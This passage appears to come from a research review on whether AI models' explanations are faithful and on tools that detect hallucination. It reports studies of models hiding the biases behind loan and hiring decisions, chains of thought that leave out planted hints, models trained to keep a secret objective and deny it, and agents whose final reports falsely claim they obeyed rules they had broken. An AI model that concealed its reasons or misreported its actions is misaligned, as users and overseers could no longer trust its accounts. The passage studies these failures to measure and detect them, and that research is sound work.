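Testing many attributes would produce some false alarms by chance, so the pipeline divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes it tests. For each attribute, it starts with a small sample and adds inputs in stages, stopping early if the evidence is strong or the attribute has almost no chance of reaching significance.

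Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. All seven date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 inputs), approve loans (2,500) and admit university applicants (1,500). The pipeline found 52 unverbalized biases, which shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. This total counts different ways of signalling the same attribute separately.

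In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the applicant, and as a concern outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the applicant. The pipeline excluded religion for the other six models because they cited it too often.

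Another pair of loan applications described a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American and called the same income strong.

Every unverbalized gender bias the pipeline found favored women, and every racial or ethnic one favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. In *EQUITRIAGE*, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tended to give women too low a priority for emergency care. The pipeline also found biases that a standard audit of race and gender would have missed. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B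 preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

A model with few unverbalized biases is not necessarily less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in the admissions task, largely because it openly mentioned applicants' backgrounds. It cited racial minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, versus 6% for GPT-4.1. Other tests of written reasoning have also found that models leave out factors that changed their answers.

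### How far to trust the pipeline

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pipeline on planted biases by instructing a Gemma model to favor certain applicants and either hide the reason or state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. The planted biases were very strong because they told the model to always approve one kind of applicant, so the test gives little evidence of how many subtle biases the pipeline misses. When they ran the loan task five times on one Gemma model, the pipeline found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. No two runs found biases in opposite directions.

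The generated variations are the weakest part of the method. The quality check removed 235 of 556 attributes (42%), including 167 of 257 in the hiring task. For example, the program couldn't shorten a résumé without deleting accomplishments, so a preference for the longer version might have been reasonable. When it changed the prestige of a candidate's school, it often changed the level of the degree too. A person who rated 75 pairs was within one point of the checking model on a five-point scale 80% of the time, so some flawed pairs probably passed the check.

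The pipeline also doesn't compare its edits with harmless paraphrases, so Yang and colleagues' objection applies to it. The consistent results partly address this objection, because Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways, including pronouns, first names and explicit labels, and an accident of wording would be unlikely to favor the same group across so many models and tasks. The evidence is weaker for a one-off result such as Spanish fluency. In a small follow-up, Spanish had a larger effect than French or German in all four models tested, which suggests that the models were responding to perceived ethnicity as well as to language skill. However, none of those effects passed the pipeline's full statistical test.

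Deciding whether a model has "cited" an attribute also takes judgement. The program's decisions matched those of human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. It sometimes treated a passing mention as a reason, which would hide some real biases from the results. The pipeline can find only biases that the suggesting model proposes, and it can't determine whether a bias is unfair. A bank, for example, might have good reasons to consider some attributes that a model uses without mentioning them.

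### What one applicant sees

The search took about 2.3 million responses to varied inputs and cost roughly $5,000. A loan applicant sees only one response, and if it is a rejection that discusses debt and income, the applicant can check those figures and will find them correct. To see evidence of bias, the applicant would have to compare the rejection with the model's decision on the other version of the application, but the model was never given that version.

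Suppose the applicant somehow gets access to the bank's model and tries the other version. With the invented counts above, the decision would flip about one time in eight. Even if it did, that single flip could easily point in the wrong direction, since 107 of the 307 flips went against the overall trend. A tester would need about 700 pairs, or 1,400 decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size at the usual 5% threshold. Someone who can use the model freely could average out the randomness in their own case by submitting each version dozens of times, but this wouldn't separate the effect of religion from that of the wording.

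The applicant would also have to guess which attribute to change, and the model's reasons suggest other ones. In one of the pairs from Gemma 3 27B, the applicant wanted $73,937 for a vacation. The model rejected the casually worded version, calling the purpose of the loan a significant red flag. It approved the formal version, saying that the applicant's finances outweighed the same concern. An applicant who saw only the rejection might ask for less money or give a better reason for the loan, but would have little cause to rewrite the application in formal English.

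## Tests of whether a model's own explanation is true

A rejected loan applicant who wants to know why will probably just ask the chatbot. Asking is the easiest way to get an explanation, since it takes one sentence and no access to the model's internals. Researchers have tested whether the replies are true, mostly by setting up situations where they already know part of the right explanation.

### An explanation is more generated text

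Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's reply to a request for its reasons isn't an explanation in the usual sense, because the model runs again and produces another series of likely tokens. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's internal numbers or the calculation behind the first answer. If the model can't access these, its account can match them only by chance. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

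A self-explanation can therefore contain hallucinations of its own. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that the case appeared in legal databases. The tenant would run the same risk by asking the chatbot to confirm that the Residential Notice Act exists.

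Sarkar's argument assumes that the model has no access to the calculation that produced its answer, which is probably too strong. While a model writes its reasons, it normally uses internal numbers computed from the question and the answer. Some information about the original calculation could therefore reach the explanation, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Sarkar thinks a model's explanations of its answers can help users think even if they don't describe how the model produced those answers. A chatbot could say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. A tenant who read a decent argument for two months' notice would at least learn that the notice period was open to question. Sarkar cites research in which guiding questions improved people's reading comprehension, but didn't test this chatbot design.

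### Predicting what the model will do next

A self-explanation may also help someone predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made every prediction twice, with and without the explanation. The score is

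normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In an invented example, the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes, here 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The real gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might have had this effect, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacement explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the original calculation, and much of Sarkar's argument therefore still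 holds.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next decision wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

This study used models, not people, as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. Results for older models were worse. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found the explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model.

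Prediction tests are also poor at finding omissions. If an explanation of a loan decision correctly describes the effect of income but leaves out a small effect of religion, it will still predict most decisions.

### The planted-hint experiment

To find omissions, researchers plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
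2. Pick a wrong option and ask again, adding a hint that points to that option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of answers changed by a hint in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. For example, if a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40, the rate is 40%.

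Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased prompts with features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern in their position. These shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought were longer when the hint went undisclosed, so length didn't indicate that an explanation was complete.

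Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. One type added no text and moved the chosen wrong option to position A. Young excluded this type from the main results, which cover 10,276 switched answers.

| Type of hint | What the prompt added | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
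| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the two figures don't show that disclosure has improved.

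Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how faithfulness is defined. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the same outputs score 74.4% when software searches for telltale phrases, 82.6% when a panel of models also judges the unclear cases, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judges every case. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet was asked whether the reasoning depended on it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel together gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet's judgments.

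Some of the apparent omissions may not be real, because a model can change its answer by chance after any edit to a prompt, as Yang and colleagues showed with harmless paraphrases. In those cases, there is no influence to disclose. Young did not control for this. Moving the wrong option to position A produced 186 switches without adding any text, which gives a rough estimate of how many switches could be due to chance. If chance produced as many under the consistency hint, it would account for more than a quarter of that hint's 650 switches, but it would account for a much smaller share under the grader and unethical hints, which each produced around 3,000.

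Users often see only part of what the model wrote. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hint-following answers contained a word from the search list, although 93% of its chains of thought did. The search probably exaggerates the gap, because the list includes ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a longer text. But someone who reads only the final answer will still miss many of the influences that the chain of thought mentions.

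Tests with planted hints show that a model's reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. They can't measure how often this happens in general, because few real prompts contain hints like a stolen answer key. Mayne and colleagues add that the newest models are less easily swayed by such hints, so there are fewer changed answers to examine.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

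A hint gives the model an answer, so little reasoning is needed. Written reasoning should be more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, notes that this is less true of difficult problems.

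Dalton studied addition of two-, four- and six-digit numbers with a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, saved at three stages of its later training. In one experiment, each version finished sums using reasoning written by another version. All three versions were more accurate with the reasoning from the last stage, so the text itself contained something useful. In another experiment, Dalton blocked the model from using one step of its reasoning and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking a step that applied a carried digit had a larger effect in the two later versions than in the first. Blocking a line that only restated the problem had little effect in any of them.

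Asking for reasoning raised the last version's accuracy by only 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly larger than the first version's gain. The experiments also covered only a small model and sums with one right method to look for.

For users, this suggests giving more weight to the steps of a long calculation than to the reasons for a quick judgement. A model that writes down each intermediate total is probably using those totals, and the user can check them. The tenant's question and the loan decisions are closer to the hint experiments, because a model can produce "one month" or "rejected" without any written steps.

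### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with the calculation inside it. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

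When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the trace didn't show the model using it. The model probably learned to describe addition from text written by people, and learned separately how to do it.

Other studies have also found models adding by unfamiliar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, much as moving the hand of a 12-hour clock forward 6 hours from 8 takes it to 2. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes a model that splits 6 + 8 into several small sums, each giving the remainder when the total is divided by a different number. The remainder is 0 for 2, and 4 for both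 5 and 10. The numbers 4 and 24 would leave the same three remainders, but the model also uses other divisors, and all the remainders together identify 14. These studies explain how the models add, but they didn't compare these methods with the models' own accounts.

Tracing also has weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified copy of the model, in which people had grouped and labelled the internal signals. The method gives a readable result for only a minority of prompts. A signal that researchers can read may also have no effect on the answer. Dalton could read the carried digits from Olmo's internal numbers quite reliably, but attempts to alter those digits almost never changed the answer as expected. The most direct attempt, replacing internal numbers with those from a sum with the opposite carry, failed in all 64 test pairs.

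The trace of 36 + 59 shows that a model can give a false account of its method even when doing so brings no advantage. The model described the school method, which it did not use, but a user can still follow that method to check whether 95 is right.

### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train models to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) paired each of 385 school-level questions with a true answer and a false one. They trained GPT-4.1 to give these answers and then, when asked, to say truthfully whether the answer was true. Next they gave the original and retrained models long tasks with an objective to keep secret, such as getting a student's email address while tutoring. The retrained model nearly always admitted the objective, while the original never did. In cases with no secret objective, the retrained model falsely confessed to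 one at most 1% of the time.

The effect is surprisingly broad for 770 short examples. But the researchers had written the secret objective into the prompt, so the model only had to report text it had been given. It reported the objective whether or not it had carried it out. With the hallucination, by contrast, nothing in the tenant's prompt marks the Residential Notice Act as invented.

In OpenAI's confession training, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer and is rewarded for the confession's honesty regardless of how good the answer was. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour, but this skill didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues attribute this to models' inability to recognize those errors. If they are right, asking a model whether it broke any instructions is more promising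 than asking whether it made something up.

Some training makes models worse at recognizing invented claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained to be persuasive invented evidence. When the researchers showed the same invented claims to versions of the model from different stages of training, later versions accepted more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes when questioned in the role of persuader than when asked directly.

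Training a model to report one kind of fault transfers only partly to other kinds. Anthropic trained models to say whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training examples, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds.

Trained self-reports can still help model auditors. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examined a model that was trained on a narrow set of obvious lies and began giving false answers much more widely. In 420 of 500 responses, its trained self-report correctly identified the wider behavior, which an auditor could not have found in the training examples. A rival method produced no correct reports of this behavior but did better on another model.

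### Omission and intent

When a model leaves a hint out of its explanation, that alone does not show that it is hiding the hint. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By that definition, evidence of lying has to include evidence about what the model believes, and the omission provides none.

Most of the results could have innocent explanations. Young suggests that training that rewards only the final answer doesn't reward a model for mentioning in its reply a hint that appeared in its reasoning. A short reply also leaves out most of a long chain of thought, whatever it contains. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of income predictions were more likely to be misleading when they involved changes in education or occupation, but not changes in race or sex. This looks more like difficulty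 in describing a complicated judgement than an attempt to hide prejudice, but it doesn't explain the unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan and hiring decisions.

False reports are more suspicious than omissions. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what AI agents wrote in their final reports after breaking a rule during a task. Of 119 reports from the six models that broke rules most often, 49 falsely stated that the agent had complied, and only 2 left the violation out. Two other models, with 10 and 5 reports, never falsely claimed compliance. Anyone with a log of the agent's actions can prove that such a report is false, but can't tell from the log whether the agent misread the rule, lost track of what it did or wrote something it could have recognized as untrue.

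Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build cases in which the model's belief was clear. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. One version assumed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked directly, said it had no information about the user's gender. Its chain of thought stated both the belief and the plan to deny it.

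Even here, most lie detectors performed poorly. Three methods that use the model's internal signals or the probabilities of its replies had median balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. A model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Without evidence of what a model believes, neither a planted hint nor an internal trace can prove that it intended to conceal anything.

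### Explanations for auditors and explanations for users

Herrera describes a distinction between "red" explanations, which help specialists explore and debug a model, and "blue" ones, which help the people it affects understand and challenge its decisions. Most of the tests above are red, since they need thousands of prompts, control over training or access to the model's internal numbers.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that methods for auditing and debugging do not automatically work as explanations for users. They think a system is explainable to its users if it gives them something stable to check and change. In their invented example, a clinic fast-tracks chest-pain patients who score at least 2 points. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) adds 1 point,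 and being over 65 adds half a point. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5 and has to wait. When the troponin result comes back high, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. The clinic then switches to a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture.

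The example is persuasive about what a user needs, but it compares a chatbot with a formula simple enough to print on a card, and no such formula could answer most questions people ask chatbots. Mayne and colleagues' results also suggest that a chatbot's reasons do help predict its decisions, though much less dependably than a points system does. Pafla and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that systems with editable intermediate steps might meet their standard.

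Sarkar makes a similar point with a program that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its user needs to know what the formula does, and gains little from learning how the model produced it. Likewise, a link to the real statute would help the tenant more than a diagram of internal signals. An audit can still help the tenant indirectly. If it finds that the chatbot favors whichever option comes first, the developer can try to remove the preference, or the chatbot can answer with the options in several different orders and compare the results before it replies.

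## Tools that detect hallucination from the model's own signals

Some tools detect possible hallucinations from the model's own signals, without consulting an outside source. They turn signs of uncertainty in the model's output or internal computations into a score, which an interface can show to the user as a warning. The four main types use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, the agreement between its answers when it is asked the same question several times, and its internal activations.

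### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least computation to obtain is the probability the model computes for every token it writes, which is available as soon as the answer is. A detector can average the logarithms of these probabilities instead of summing them, so that long answers do not look less certain just because they contain more tokens.

Suppose the tenant's chatbot wrote "One month is enough" as four tokens with probabilities of 67%, 98%, 90% and 95%. The average logarithm is about −0.144, which gives a typical probability of 87% per token. Perplexity, a common score, is 1 divided by that probability, here about 1.16, and a higher value means less confidence. Averaging hides much of the uncertainty about "One", the only word the tenant cares about, because the three words after it are predictable.

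A more serious problem is that token probabilities depend on how the model words an answer as well as which answer it gives. A model that would always name Paris as the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", and so look uncertain about the answer.

The method also needs the probabilities, which some providers hide. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround that uses a second, openly available model to compute probabilities for the finished answer. These measure the second model's uncertainty, which may differ a lot from that of the model that wrote the answer.

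### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 publications on this method. Most researchers prompt the model for a percentage, or for a phrase ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", which they convert to a number. Others train the model to state a suitable level of confidence without being asked.

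Prompting takes almost no effort and works with any chatbot, so the tenant could do it. But the reply can be as wrong as the answer it describes. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' use of uncertain language depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. In some cases, confident phrases accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones.

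Converting phrases to numbers adds another source of error. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

In a refinement called P(True), the model first produces several answers. It then receives this list, along with its main answer, and labels the main answer "(a) True" or "(b) False". The detector uses the probability of the token "a", rather than the model's wording, as the confidence score. This requires access to token probabilities and usually some solved examples in the prompt.

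A model's stated confidence can also display the result of another detector. In one method that Ulmer and colleagues describe, a separate program estimates how likely the model is to be right, and that estimate controls how confidently the model words its answer.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

If a model has no good basis for an answer, it will often give a different one when asked again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this variation into a score. They aimed to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They call these errors confabulations, though Kim and colleagues use that word for questions that a model gets wrong however they are worded.

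The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p, and the entropy over the groups.

The formula for semantic entropy is

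H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard version calculates the shares from the probabilities of the answers. A "discrete" version just counts the answers in each group. It performs about as well and needs only the text, so it works on models that reveal nothing else.

Suppose the law requires two months' notice. In ten attempts, the tenant's chatbot answers "one month" six times, "two months" three times and "three months" once, in various wordings. The entropy is

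H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. With ten samples, the lowest possible entropy is 0 and the highest is ln 10 (about 2.30), when every answer means something different. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here.

Now suppose the chatbot answers "one month" all ten times. There is only one group, its share is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues state. Such errors include common misconceptions in the training text and systematic failures of reasoning.

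The score also applies to the question, not to the answer a user sees. In the first case, it is 0.90 whether the chatbot displays "one month" or the correct "two months". So a high score is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

The grouping step can fail too. The researchers asked the model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

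Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and gave them no documents to consult. The table shows the average over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
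| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

These figures include all wrong answers, even the consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so they probably understate how well the method detects arbitrary errors. The models tested are now old, and more capable ones may make a different mix of errors.

Longer texts need extra steps because a paragraph contains many facts and the model may mention different ones each time. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had software split the text into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The discrete version of semantic entropy detected errors in these biographies better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

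This repetition takes a lot of computation. Even for a single short answer, the model has to write ten extra ones, and grouping them can take up to 90 comparisons if no two agree. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that needs less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids resampling by training a small program to predict the semantic entropy from the model's internal numbers. Later researchers compared this prediction with actual sampling and found it competitive but somewhat less accurate.

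### How a probe is trained

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

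The h values are the hidden state, the w values are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that give high scores to hallucinated text and low scores to the rest. This requires many labelled examples.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that mark suspect names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They trained them as follows:

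1. They asked open models thousands of questions that call for long, detailed answers about people, scientific topics, court cases and references.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details in the answers, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported or not.
3. The researchers recorded the hidden state for each token, at a layer near the end of the model, and adjusted the probe's weights to match the labels.

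A hallucinated detail may contain only one wrong token, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Later in training, a probe therefore has to give a high score to at least one token in a hallucinated detail, but a low score to every token in a supported one.

Once trained, a linear probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the hidden states. An interface can color each word by its score as it appears. In a sample of legal writing, the probe highlighted invented details about a court case, including a false statement that something happened at a man's home in San Diego. In the tenant's answer, a successful probe would highlight only "section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 1994", so the tenant would know what to look up.

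### How well probes find invented details

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with other detectors on several open models. The table gives the AUROC for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a probe with adapters, small trainable parts added throughout the model.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
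| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA: short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH: mathematical reasoning | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was greatest on long answers. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty during training that kept the changes small.

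Even a probe that scores 0.90 makes many mistakes. On long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated details at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 details, 20 of them hallucinated. The probe would flag 14 of the hallucinated details and miss 6. It would also flag 8 of the 80 supported details, so more than a third of the flagged details would be false alarms.

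The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia text, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Details that Claude couldn't confirm or refute counted as hallucinated, which probably penalised some true but obscure facts. The AUROC therefore measures agreement with these labels, which isn't quite the same as detecting falsehoods.

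Obeso and colleagues also point out that many errors have no invented part to highlight. If the chatbot cited a real housing law for a notice period that the law doesn't contain, both the law and the notice period would exist, and only the connection between them would be false. Their probes sometimes mark longer phrases of this kind, but the method wasn't designed for it.

They also had the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a cut-off. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, much as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

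*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can detect more complex patterns, and highlights suspect tokens in the same way.

### Probes on new subjects

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

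Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether classifiers trained to detect hallucination in one subject also work in others. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) and six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Each classifier relied on a small set of individual neurons. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training but 0.563 on the others, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

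The classifiers transferred unevenly between domains. Those trained on law reached an AUROC of 0.698 on science, and those trained on science reached 0.722 on law. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the classifier mostly gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones.

This study probably overstates the problem for hallucination in the ordinary sense, because it counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including wrong judgements about whether code has a security flaw or whether financial news is positive. Some of its test sets had as few as 26 examples. Still, other researchers have found similar drops between sets of factual questions. In *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), probes trained on three general question sets did much worse on biomedical questions. A new method,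 which removes the part of the answer's internal representation that overlaps with the question, beat the strongest older probe by 10 to 21 AUROC points.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that the average hidden state for hallucinated answers differs from the average for correct ones, and that a linear probe mostly measures how far an answer lies in the direction of this difference. The directions for different datasets are almost at right angles, so a probe trained on one dataset detects very little in another. A probe retrained on 500 labelled examples from the new dataset reached an average AUROC above 0.70.

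Probes seem to transfer more easily between models than between subjects. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe built on one model to check text written by another, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which looks for the faulty step in a chain of thought, reports a similar contrast. Its main detector scored 0.90 to 0.92 whichever model supplied the training data, but 0.59 to 0.91 on datasets left out of training.

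A separate open model can therefore check the output of a closed chatbot. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested four such "observer" models. Probes trained on one collection of texts had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another collection, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training data included summaries.

The probes in Obeso and colleagues' study transferred much better than most, scoring near 0.9 on medical answers that weren't in their training data. One likely reason is that they were trained on about 25,000 responses across many subjects, while Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier on about 1,000 questions from a single subject. The variety of the examples matters, since probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 AUROC worse on long ones.

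Yona and colleagues take the poor transfer of probes as a sign that models often lack the information needed to separate true answers from false ones, but the evidence doesn't settle this. A probe can also fail on a new subject because the information is there in a different form. The gains from retraining and from better methods suggest that this explains at least part of the failure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

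Probes can detect a pattern without showing what the model uses it for. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have found more specific signals of whether a model recognizes a name.

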